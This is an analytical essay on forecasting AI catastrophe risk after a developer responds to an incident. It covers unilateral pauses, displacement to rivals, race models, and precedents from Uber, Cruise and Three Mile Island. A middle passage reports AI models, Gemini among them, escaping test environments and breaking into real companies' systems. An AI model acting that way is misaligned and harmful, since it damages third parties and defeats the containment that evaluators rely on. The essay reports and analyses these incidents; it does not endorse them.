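A short pause can still lower risk after it ends if the developer uses the time to improve safety. Suppose a developer pauses for three months, which halves its risk during the pause, and builds a safeguard in that time that lowers its risk by 20% for the other nine months. The forecast falls to 11.08%. The pause would get more news coverage, but it accounts for 0.27 points of the reduction, while the safeguard accounts for 0.33.

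### Displacement

The calculations above also assume that the other four developers are as dangerous as before. But one company's slowdown may make its rivals more dangerous. A small amount of this *displacement* is enough to cancel the benefit.

Suppose one developer halves its risk for the year and each rival's risk rises by 10%, to 4.4% with the weakness and 1.1% without. The forecast is then 11.47%, so four fifths of the benefit is lost. A rise of about 12.4% in the rivals' risks would cancel all of it. Under the sum approximation, the four rivals together need to add only half of one developer's risk to cancel the benefit, so each rival's risk has to rise by an eighth, or 12.5%.

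Conversely, if the response leads each rival to lower its own risk by about 13%, the forecast falls back to 9.42%. A fairly small reaction from the rivals, in either direction, can therefore change the forecast as much as the response itself does.

Risk can move to rivals in several ways. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave a company that has stopped building them, and they will take their knowledge with them. Computing power can move too. Astral Codex Ten points out that a company that commits not to use its computers will struggle to raise money for them, and that cloud providers will rent the machines to somebody else. The leading project could end up with more talent and computing power than before, in which case the pause would speed up progress.

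Customers can also switch to another developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, and it noted that people could already reproduce the weakness in question in rival systems. During such a suspension, the risk moves with any customer who switches to one of those rivals.

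The last channel is a developer's lead over its competitors. A company that is well ahead has time to work on safety, and it loses that time when a competitor catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point about monitoring. A leader that can verify its rival is far from being able to deploy can ignore the competition for a while and decide on the merits. As the rival gets close, this period ends, and whichever side is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

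Forecasters should expect the most displacement from the responses that look most impressive. A developer that stops training may lose staff, computers, customers and its lead, but one that fixes the configuration of its tests will probably lose none of these.

The forecast may also miss some displacement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers worry a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. If the forecast's target covers only five American developers and the risk moves to a sixth one in China, the forecast will fall while the danger to everybody stays the same or rises. This error would come from the choice of target, so calculations about the five developers would not reveal it.

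### A race in which fear changes nothing

Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on their incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the most pessimistic account, and its conclusion about warning shots is based on a short algebraic argument.

Two players, which the paper takes to be countries, are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the winner collects a prize V. With probability 1 − π it is not, and both players suffer a loss D, whichever of them deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize, which the paper sets at roughly zero. With S at zero, the payoffs are:

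leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player compares leading with following. The loss from a disaster, D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so its size does not affect the decision. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

For instance, suppose the prize is 20, the cost is 10, a disaster is a loss of 100 and the chance of safety is 80%. The leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both players want to lead. After a warning shot, both believe a disaster would be twice as bad as they had thought. The leader now expects to lose 34 and the follower 40, so leading is still better by 6, as before. However, each player would be better off if neither deployed.

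The problem gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own system would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. With a disaster of 100, leading is better by 16. With a disaster of 200, it is better by 26, because each player gains more by keeping a rival it considers less careful out of first place. This belief is likely after an incident at a single developer. Rivals who blame the incident on that developer's carelessness will feel more entitled to get there first, and they may sincerely think that doing so would benefit the world.

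One reason not to take the result at face value is that the paper treats a warning shot as news about D, the size of the disaster. A real incident is mostly news about π, the chance that a system is safe, and unlike D, π affects the choice between leading and following. If the incident in the example convinced both players that the chance of safety was 40%, each would lose 62 by leading and 60 by following, so neither would want to go first. This holds only because the prize is small compared with the cost. With a prize of 1,000, the chance of safety would have to fall below 1% before either player held back, so people who expect artificial general intelligence to be enormously valuable will race despite nearly any evidence of danger.

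The second, more basic reason is that each player in this model can only deploy or let the other side deploy. Neither can hold back and lead the other to do the same. The paper states that it describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. But a forecaster judging a one-developer response wants to know whether one side's restraint can change what the other does, and the model assumes that it can't.

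### Rivals who can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh's two models give different answers, so they don't settle how much one developer's change lowers the total risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until they decide to stop, and each sees immediately when the other has stopped. After one firm stops, the other continues only while the rate at which development raises its profits exceeds the rate at which a disaster is likely to end them. Each firm can work this out in advance, so it knows that its own stop will lead the other to stop. The race ends when the risk of disaster overtakes the growth in profits, or earlier.

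That is a real argument for going first, but it holds only under demanding conditions. If it takes too long to find out that a rival has stopped, both firms may race forever. The same can happen if each thinks the other might never stop, and it always happens when trust is low enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* made the general point in 2019 that companies that distrust each other don't expect anyone to return a favour. Even when stopping is possible, each firm would prefer the other to stop first.

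The level of risk at which the modelled firms stop is also alarmingly high. They care only about profits, so a company that expects another year of development to raise its profits by 30% will continue until the risk of disaster is roughly 30% a year. It would not slow down at the 11.68% risk in the five-developer example. Real executives presumably have reasons besides lost income to avoid a catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make restraint easier.

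*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down, pause and start again, which is closer to what AI companies do. When the danger is low compared with the profits from racing, firms race. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer stable. In between, there are two stable outcomes, and in one numerical case the same opening move can lead to either. The leader slows to the pace at which safety research is advancing, and its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

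The disagreement with *Strategic Preemption* comes from different assumptions about what the rival can do. If mutual restraint is possible, greater danger makes it easier to sustain, because both sides have more to lose from a race. Otherwise, greater danger changes nothing or makes things worse. None of these models is based on data about AI companies, and all of them have only two players. They are most useful as a list of things to check after a response: whether rivals can see it, whether they believe it will last, and whether the danger looks large to them compared with the money at stake.

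### The argument about going first

Most people at the leading companies seem to think that a unilateral slowdown is pointless or harmful. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but would mainly change who is in the lead. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company also warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on. This view suits AI companies' interests, but that doesn't make it false.

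Alexander, who has no AI company to protect, agrees. He thinks removing any one company would slow AI progress by "less than 10%", and only if the company locked up its staff and computers and promised not to use them. He thinks progress would more likely speed up. The most safety-conscious company would also lose its influence over everyone else, and its collapse would discourage people from listening to those who worry about AI.

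His figure is for the speed of progress, so converting it into a risk estimate requires an extra assumption. If risk falls in proportion to speed, removing one developer lowers the forecast by less than a tenth, from 11.68% to no less than about 10.5%. Without displacement, removing one of the five would lower it to 9.50%. His 10% therefore implies that each rival's risk rises by about 11%, and his more pessimistic guess implies a larger rise. But his estimate is for a company that drops out of the race altogether, so we can infer little from it about a developer that keeps working and adds a safeguard.

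He would prefer companies to use their influence to bring about a joint slowdown. They could say publicly that they will pause if all their competitors do, lobby for government action, and pay for technology that lets rivals check on each other. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, makes a similar argument. It cites "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort, according to Import AI.

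The argument for one developer slowing down first is that it would make a joint slowdown more likely. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, work only on safety, let outsiders verify this and ask other developers to join. The post predicts that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not catch up much in three months. It cites as a precedent Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

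In the five-developer example, the direct benefit of such a pause is small, since a complete three-month stop lowers the total risk by 0.54 points. The proposal is worthwhile only if it influences other people, and the evidence that it would is thin. In the Mythos example, an official asked for a new institute, which is a weaker response than a rival slowing down. The post also relies on statements by the heads of rival companies that they would stop if the others did. But Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other competitor would pause, and one company stopping doesn't meet that condition. A commenter on the post objects that a company can use a unilateral pause only once, with a very low chance of setting off a global one.

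Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, and that the heads of the AI companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things". He favours pauses of at least a few months when somebody is close to training a very dangerous model, with people and computers moving from capabilities to safety, though he presents this as a task for governments. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, also questions the common view that coordination is hopelessly hard. If they are right that so few people have to agree, one of those people going first could matter more than Alexander allows.

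*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race. If so, slowing down should make them somewhat less likely to race, and displacement might even be negative. The size of that effect is unknown, but about 13% per rival would be enough to undo the whole increase from the incident.

The two sides mostly disagree about a pause that others might join. Once rivals have seen the response and carried on as before, the main benefit claimed for going first has not materialised, at least for now. That leaves the forecaster with the direct reduction of at most 1.09 points, minus displacement. If the change is a safeguard that puts little burden on the developer, she can reasonably ignore displacement and stay close to 10.59%. If it is a long halt in training, she should assume that rivals offset much of the reduction, and a forecast somewhere above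 11% is easier to defend.

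## What a response, or silence from the others, tells a forecaster

The 10.59% forecast accounts for how the developer's change affects its own risk, but not for why the developer made the change. After an incident, a developer knows far more than the public. Its engineers can read the model's logs, repeat the test and look for earlier cases that nobody noticed. If the developer then chooses an expensive response, the incident may have been worse than it looked from outside.

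Suppose the developer would respond with probability 80% if the shared weakness exists and 50% if it does not. A response then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The odds of the weakness were 1 to 1 after the incident, so they rise to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 8/13, or 61.5%. The developer has still halved its own risk, so the forecaster uses the lower totals for the five developers, 16.764% with the weakness and 4.421% without it:

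(8/13 × 16.764%) + (5/13 × 4.421%) = 12.02%

The forecast was 11.68% before the response, so it has risen even though the safety improvement is genuine and created no danger. The improvement cut that developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2.5% to 1.4%, but the response is also evidence of the weakness, which raises the estimate for each of the other four from 2.5% to 2.8%. With these numbers, a response raises the overall forecast if it is more than about 1.43 times as likely with the weakness as without it.

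By the same logic, she should be somewhat reassured if the developer investigates and changes nothing. That outcome has a 20% chance if the weakness exists and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so the probability of the weakness falls to 28.6% and the forecast to 8.78%, which is lower than before the incident. This result depends on the developer being honest and competent enough to act on a bad finding. If it would have ignored the problem anyway, its inaction isn't evidence either way.

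Before the developer decides, the chance of a response is 65%, and the two possible forecasts average 10.88%. The 11.68% forecast was higher because it was calculated on the assumption that nobody would respond. A forecaster who had allowed for a likely response would therefore raise her forecast by more than a percentage point when the response came.

### Which responses are informative

Economists and political scientists study this problem under the name *costly signals*. A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. A public promise to keep a model offline until outsiders have checked it would qualify. Under this definition, a costly signal is mainly evidence that the response will last.

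To infer what a developer knows from its response, a forecaster has to ask whether the developer would have paid for the same response if its investigation had gone well. Suppose halting a training run costs $100 million. A developer that has found a deep flaw expects to lose $300 million in accidents and lawsuits if it carries on, while one that has found a wrong setting expects to lose $20 million. Only the developer with the deep flaw halts, so the halt reveals the flaw. Both would pay $5 million for a safety review, and neither would pay $1 billion for a longer halt, so outsiders learn nothing from seeing the review or from not seeing the longer halt.

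A response that the developer had no choice about is also uninformative, however much it cost. If the law requires a pause after every serious incident, the pause is certain with or without the shared weakness, and the forecaster should go back to 10.59%. Bad publicity or departing customers can have nearly the same effect. (A regulator that picks out one developer may have seen evidence of its own, in which case the order reflects what the regulator knows.)

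The developer's usual behaviour matters too. In each row of this table, the developer halves its risk:

| Reason for the response | Chance of it with the weakness | Chance without | Probability of the weakness afterwards | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires it | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10.59% |
| Publicity would have forced almost anyone to act | 90% | 85% | 51.4% | 10.77% |
| The developer is cautious and responds to most incidents | 90% | 80% | 52.9% | 10.96% |
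| The running example | 80% | 50% | 61.5% | 12.02% |
| The developer hardly ever changes anything, but did this time | 30% | 5% | 85.7% | 15.00% |

The bottom row is the most alarming, although many people would probably find it encouraging that a careless company had finally taken safety seriously.

Outsiders can rarely be sure which row applies. Researchers have the same difficulty with product recalls. Reviewing recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) list several ways to interpret a recall, including as a signal of low quality, an act of social responsibility and a sign that the firm has learned something.

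What the developer changes can help show whether its rivals share the weakness. A developer that rewrites its training method has probably found something wrong with it, and its rivals may use the same method. If it only corrects the settings of one test, its investigators probably blame the test. If such a narrow fix is half as likely when the developers share a weakness as when they don't, seeing it cancels the update from the incident. The probability of a shared weakness returns to one third, and the forecast returns to 9.42% before counting any benefit from the fix.

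### Why the other developers might be silent

The four rivals have announced no change. It is tempting to conclude that they don't care, but there are at least five explanations, and each has a different effect on the forecast:

| Explanation | What would support it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They were already safer | Records show that they had the safeguard before the incident, or their models behave well when outsiders repeat the test | Lower, because their risks are smaller than she assumed |
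| They looked and found nothing | They publish what they searched and how, or let an outside reviewer repeat the search | Lower, because the shared weakness is less likely |
| They did not look | Auditors or employees report that nobody checked, or the necessary logs no longer exist | Unchanged |
| They fear losing ground | They support a rule that would bind everyone, and make the change as soon as it does | Unchanged or slightly higher, because they may know of a problem and be leaving it alone |
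| They acted privately | Suppliers, regulators or affected companies confirm the change, or it appears in the documents for the next model | Lower, once she knows what they did |

A published search is much better evidence than silence. A thorough search has perhaps a 70% chance of finding the shared weakness if it exists. If one rival publishes such a search that found nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.3. The probability of the weakness then falls from 61.5% to 32.4%, and the forecast from 12.02% to 8.42%.

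Suppose a rival never announces a clean result. There is a 50% chance that it searched for the weakness and, if it found it, a 50% chance that it would tell anyone. The probability that it stays silent is 82.5% if the weakness exists and 100% if it doesn't, so its silence lowers the forecast only to 11.44%.

A developer that stays silent after another developer's incident may still have changed its behaviour. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in 2026, other developers began checking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such review, during which the company stopped its cyber evaluations a week before it told the public. For that week, Anthropic looked to outsiders like a developer that had changed nothing.

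Google was silent for much longer. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by an outside company called Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September. According to *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, a Polish news report from RMF24, Google had meanwhile investigated and notified the owners of the systems and federal agencies. It also worked with Irregular to change the tests.

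Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no misalignment and no need for public disclosure because, it said, the break-ins had done no harm and the model stopped after identifying the systems as real. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, thought that Google had disclosed the break-ins too late and ruled out a more serious problem too quickly. Whoever is right, a forecaster would have been wrong to infer from Google's silence in August that it had found nothing or done nothing.

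### How long to wait

The longer the other developers stay silent, the stronger the evidence that they won't follow. A forecaster can work out how strong that evidence is if she writes down at the start the chance that another developer will follow at all and how long it would typically take.

Say she gives a 40% chance that another developer will eventually follow, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages eight weeks. With this distribution, a developer that is going to follow but hasn't yet done so is always equally likely to act in the coming week. About 22% of followers would act within two weeks and 63% within eight. The chance that a follower is still silent after *t* weeks is e^(−t/8), and a developer that will never follow is certain to be silent, so by Bayes' rule:

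chance that it will still follow = 0.4e^(−t/8) / (0.4e^(−t/8) + 0.6)

To see what this does to the forecast, assume that a second developer would also halve its risk for the year. That would lower the 12.02% to 10.76%. Weighting the two figures by the chance of a follower gives the last column:

| Weeks of silence | Chance that another developer will still follow | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 11.52% |
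| 2 | 34% | 11.59% |
| 4 | 29% | 11.66% |
| 8 | 20% | 11.77% |
| 16 | 8% | 11.91% |

Two weeks of silence from other developers should barely change a forecast. It is too early to say within days that the rest of the industry has ignored an incident, because that conclusion would take months to justify. It would take even longer if developers are slow to respond. With an average delay of 26 weeks, eight weeks of silence would lower the chance only to 33%. The delay also includes the time until the public hears of the response, which Google's case suggests can add weeks.

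People find this kind of reasoning hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about searching a desk for a letter and waiting for a late bus. In the bus problem, there is a 60% chance that the route is still running, and if it is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute intervals. The chance that it will still come falls to 5/9 after five minutes without a bus, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. No student who gave numbers got all three right. The most common mistakes came from holding something constant. Some students kept the chance at 60% however long the wait, while others subtracted ten percentage points for every five minutes.

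Unlike the developers, the bus has a deadline. As the half-hour runs out, the bus becomes less likely to come at all but more likely to come in the next five minutes, because there are fewer five-minute intervals left in which it could come. An exponential delay has no deadline, so both chances fall as time passes. If a rival has promised a decision by a certain date, the forecaster should use something more like the bus calculation and pay most attention to what happens as the date approaches.

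### When several responses carry the evidence of one

If all the rivals later adopt the same safeguard, some may have copied the others, so their adoption may not amount to five separate judgements that the danger is real.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an *information cascade* as a situation in which people do best to act without regard to their own private information. In the paper's simplest model, an option is equally likely to be good or bad. People choose in turn whether to adopt it, and each has a private clue that is right more often than wrong. They see earlier people's choices but not their clues.

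Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her choice. If his clue agrees with hers, he does the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. When Ann and Bob have both adopted, Carol should adopt even if her clue is negative, because Ann's and Bob's clues together probably outweigh hers. Everyone after Carol can see that she would have adopted either way, so they learn nothing from her choice, face the same decision she did, and adopt too.

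If the clues are right 70% of the time, two adoptions have a likelihood ratio of about 3.05, which raises a probability from 50% to 75%. The third, fourth and fifth adoptions add no further evidence. A forecaster who counted all five as independent would get a likelihood ratio of 69 and a probability of almost 99%.

Copying can start even sooner when a group has what Bikhchandani and colleagues call a *fashion leader*, someone whom others regard as better informed. If Ann's clue is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Bob should defer to her immediately, and the whole group ends up relying on her clue. A developer that has just had a serious incident is an obvious fashion leader, since it has seen things that its rivals haven't.

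Copied safeguards can still reduce risk. In the running example, if all five developers halve their risk and the four rivals are only copying, the probability of the weakness stays at 61.5% and the forecast falls to 6.86%. If each rival had instead responded to its own evidence, with the same likelihood ratio of 1.6, the probability of the weakness would be 91% and the forecast 8.99%. For a given set of safeguards, it is therefore better news that the rivals were copying. But a cascade of copying is fragile, because everyone in it relies on a small amount of evidence and a little contrary news can make them all change course. Silence can spread in the same way, with later developers doing nothing because earlier ones did nothing.

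Announcements of incidents can overlap too, even when nobody is copying. Semafor reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and Google later became the fourth such developer. OpenAI said Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a fault that gave internet access to models that had been told they had none. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" from the first. In one test, an invented company name happened to match a real website, and a few models attacked the site.

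Irregular has an obvious interest in describing one problem instead of several, and its account doesn't fully match Anthropic's, which describes three incidents in three different test scenarios. But the developers agree that the tests were misconfigured. A forecaster should count the four announcements as little more than one piece of evidence about how often AI companies lose control of their tests.

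Constantin concludes that the story is about managing a supplier, whereas four independent failures would have been about the models. That goes a little too far, because the announcements are also evidence of how models behave when they can reach a real target and believe it is part of an exercise. They cover models from four developers, and all four broke into real systems. Irregular considers this unremarkable because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily break into it. Even so, the forecaster should count the evidence separately for each hypothesis, since four announcements can be nearly redundant for one and not for another.

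## How often a response has spread beyond the company that had the accident

The 40% chance that another developer would eventually follow was only an assumption. To improve on it, a forecaster needs to look at what companies in other industries did after a competitor's accident. There doesn't seem to be a dataset showing how often they changed their behaviour, so she has to rely on a few well-documented cases and some studies of whole industries.

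The forecaster also has to decide what counts as following another company's response. It is fairly common for a competitor to stop work for a week after an accident at another company, but much rarer for one to rebuild its safety procedures in response.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the next day. A week later Arizona's governor, who usually favoured light regulation, suspended the company's tests in the state, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*. In May Uber ended its self-driving programme in Arizona and dismissed 300 test drivers, according to Pullen (2018) in *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*.

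The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records that Uber returned to public roads on 20 December, nine months after the crash. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, compared with a limit of 45 mph before the crash.

Other companies reacted in very different ways. The table draws on Edelstein's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* and CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*:

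| Company | What it did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Stopped all tests on public roads | Nine months |
| Toyota | Stopped tests on US public roads | More than a month |
| Nvidia, which supplied chips for Uber's cars | Stopped its own tests | Until it had learned more about the crash |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride | Stopped tests in Boston because the city asked them to | Just over a week |
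| Waymo | Carried on | No halt |

Waymo carried on, and in the same week as Nvidia's halt it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 more cars and open a commercial taxi service in Phoenix, the metropolitan area that includes Tempe.

So two companies, Toyota and Nvidia, are the only ones in the table that stopped of their own accord after a rival's accident. Toyota's reason had little to do with its technology, since it said that it wanted to give its test drivers time to deal with the death emotionally. Several dozen companies were testing self-driving cars in the United States around then, so two halts come to a few per cent of the industry. (Some small companies may have paused without any journalist noticing.)

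The details of the crash help explain why so few other companies followed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous positions. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and the only operator in the car was looking at her phone.

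A competitor whose cars all had two people and working emergency brakes could reasonably see most of this as Uber's problem. Uber fixed nearly all of it before its cars went back on the road.

NTSB's chairman told the US Senate in November 2019 that Uber had improved, but that the agency was still worried about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019, in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). The agency's own count gives some support to this concern. Since 2017 the federal government had been inviting developers to submit a voluntary report on their safety practices. By late 2019, 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its report eight months after the crash. Some of the others would presumably have submitted theirs anyway, so probably less than a quarter of the industry reported because of the crash.

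A slower response began in April 2019, when a group of carmakers and the engineering body SAE International formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019) names Toyota, GM and Ford among its members. The consortium's first publication, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), dealt with the weakness that the Tempe crash had exposed. The subject suggests that the crash influenced the consortium's work, although the carmakers may have had other reasons to cooperate. The publication came out twenty months after Herzberg's death, and AVSC announced Waymo as a member only in February 2023, nearly five years after her death. Someone forecasting only the year after the crash would have been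 right to ignore both events.

### When everyone changes except the company that crashed

An earlier accident had the opposite result. In 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot system was in a fatal collision with a lorry near Williston, Florida, on a road with cross traffic, which Tesla had not designed the system for. The NTSB then asked Tesla and other carmakers to stop drivers from switching on such systems in conditions they were not built for. Sumwalt told the Senate that five other carmakers had replied and described the steps they were taking. Tesla replied that the limits did not apply, because the driver decides where to use the system. In March 2019 another Tesla was in a fatal crash in very similar circumstances.

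This is better evidence for spread than Tempe, although the five carmakers were answering a letter from a federal agency and may have planned some of those steps before the crash. It probably helped that the agency asked each company for one specific change. After Tempe, the governor of Arizona acted against Uber alone, and the NTSB criticised the state for not setting up a proper approval process for everyone else.

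### Cruise leaves San Francisco and Waymo grows

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented information about them. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

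Cruise resumed some testing in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but in December of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

Waymo was running driverless taxis on the same streets and kept operating. In March 2024 California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. Within about two years of the accident at its main American rival, Waymo had grown to many times its earlier size and the rival had left the business. By February 2026 Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

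It isn't clear what Waymo should have copied from Cruise. Cruise left the streets because a regulator no longer trusted it, and a company that still has the regulator's trust has no reason to leave. The useful response would have been to check whether Waymo's cars could also drag someone they had hit. Waymo may well have done this without telling anyone, as Google did after its break-ins in 2026.

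The case also complicates the earlier argument about displacement. If Waymo's cars were safer than Cruise's, every passenger who switched to Waymo made the streets slightly safer. The same could happen in AI if customers leave a careless developer for a careful one. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of which developer customers are moving to before counting displacement as bad news.

### Three Mile Island

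In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. A similar accident had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there recovered in time, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island.

This time the response covered the whole industry. By the end of 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants, rates what they find and circulates lessons from failures, so that another incident like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stopped issuing new operating licences for months, then required changes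 to control rooms, staff training and emergency plans at plants that had had no accident.

Uber's rivals could treat a death in Tempe as Uber's affair. Nuclear companies could not do the same with Three Mile Island, for at least four reasons:

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rivals pay for another company's accident? | Yes, by law | No | No, and Waymo gained customers |
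| Was there a regulator with power over all of them? | Yes, a federal one | Hardly, and 21 states still had no rules in 2019 | Yes, in California, but it acted against Cruise alone |
| Did they share the cause? | Largely, in training and in how they handled warnings | In part | Unclear |
| Could the public tell the companies apart? | Barely | Yes | Yes |

The shared liability came from the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear insurance. From 1975 it required the owner of every large reactor to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than ordinary insurance would cover. The larger threat was political. People frightened by Three Mile Island feared nuclear power, not the utility that ran the plant, so a second accident could have ended the whole industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this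 dependence.

These cases can't show which of the four reasons mattered most. All four were present in 1979, while at most two were present, and only partly, after either of the car accidents. The facts are therefore consistent both with the view that INPO exists because of shared liability and with the view that it exists because of the regulator.

Accidents at different frontier AI developers probably share many causes, as they do in nuclear power. Otherwise, frontier AI is more like self-driving cars. No law makes one developer pay for another's catastrophe, and no regulator licenses all of them. The public can tell ChatGPT from Claude, although it might stop caring about the difference after a bad enough accident. The response to an AI incident will therefore probably spread less than the response to Three Mile Island did, unless the incident itself changes the law.

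### Industries where researchers counted every failure

The cases above are famous, so estimating a frequency from them is risky. Some researchers have avoided this problem by studying all the failures in an industry.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and smaller incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They measured learning as a fall in an airline's later rate of accidents and incidents. Airlines improved more when their previous failures had varied causes, which made it harder to settle for a simple explanation such as pilot error. But this held mainly for specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which did many kinds of flying, learned instead from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. So airlines under the same regulator differed in whether they learned from each other.

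Kim and Miner (2007) asked in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive if other banks had already failed or nearly failed, and found evidence that banks learn from both. The near-failures are the closer parallel to a serious AI incident. When a bank almost collapses and recovers, others can learn both what went wrong and what saved it.

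The third study, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. If that holds for AI developers, a response that does spread may also be slow to fade.

Together these studies are good evidence that companies don't ignore each other's failures. But they don't give the forecaster the probability she needs, because they measure performance rather than how many companies changed. Suppose an industry has five equal companies, and its accident rate falls by 10% after one of them has a disaster. All five may have become 10% safer, or the company that had the disaster may have halved its risk while the other four did nothing. The average is the same in both cases, but the response spread only in the first.

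AI developers also have less to learn from than airlines, banks and launch organisations did. Those industries have had many failures over decades, and investigators usually worked out the causes. AI developers have had few serious incidents and often can't explain why a model did what it did. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasises this difference. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace it to probable causes such as damaged wiring and a leaking coolant line, and they redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, which gives rivals less to copy than a redesigned part would.

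### Soares's argument that warning shots would change little

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued more generally for pessimism. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how governments respond to a warning.

Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares thought that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned, whether or not such work had anything to do with it. Hardly anybody would have lost by a ban, because the work has few supporters and makes little money, yet he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that governments that failed this test would also fail the harder one of AI, where far more money favours carrying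 on and the danger is harder to see. Three years later, *If Anyone Builds It* reported that the research was still going on largely without restriction, although the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

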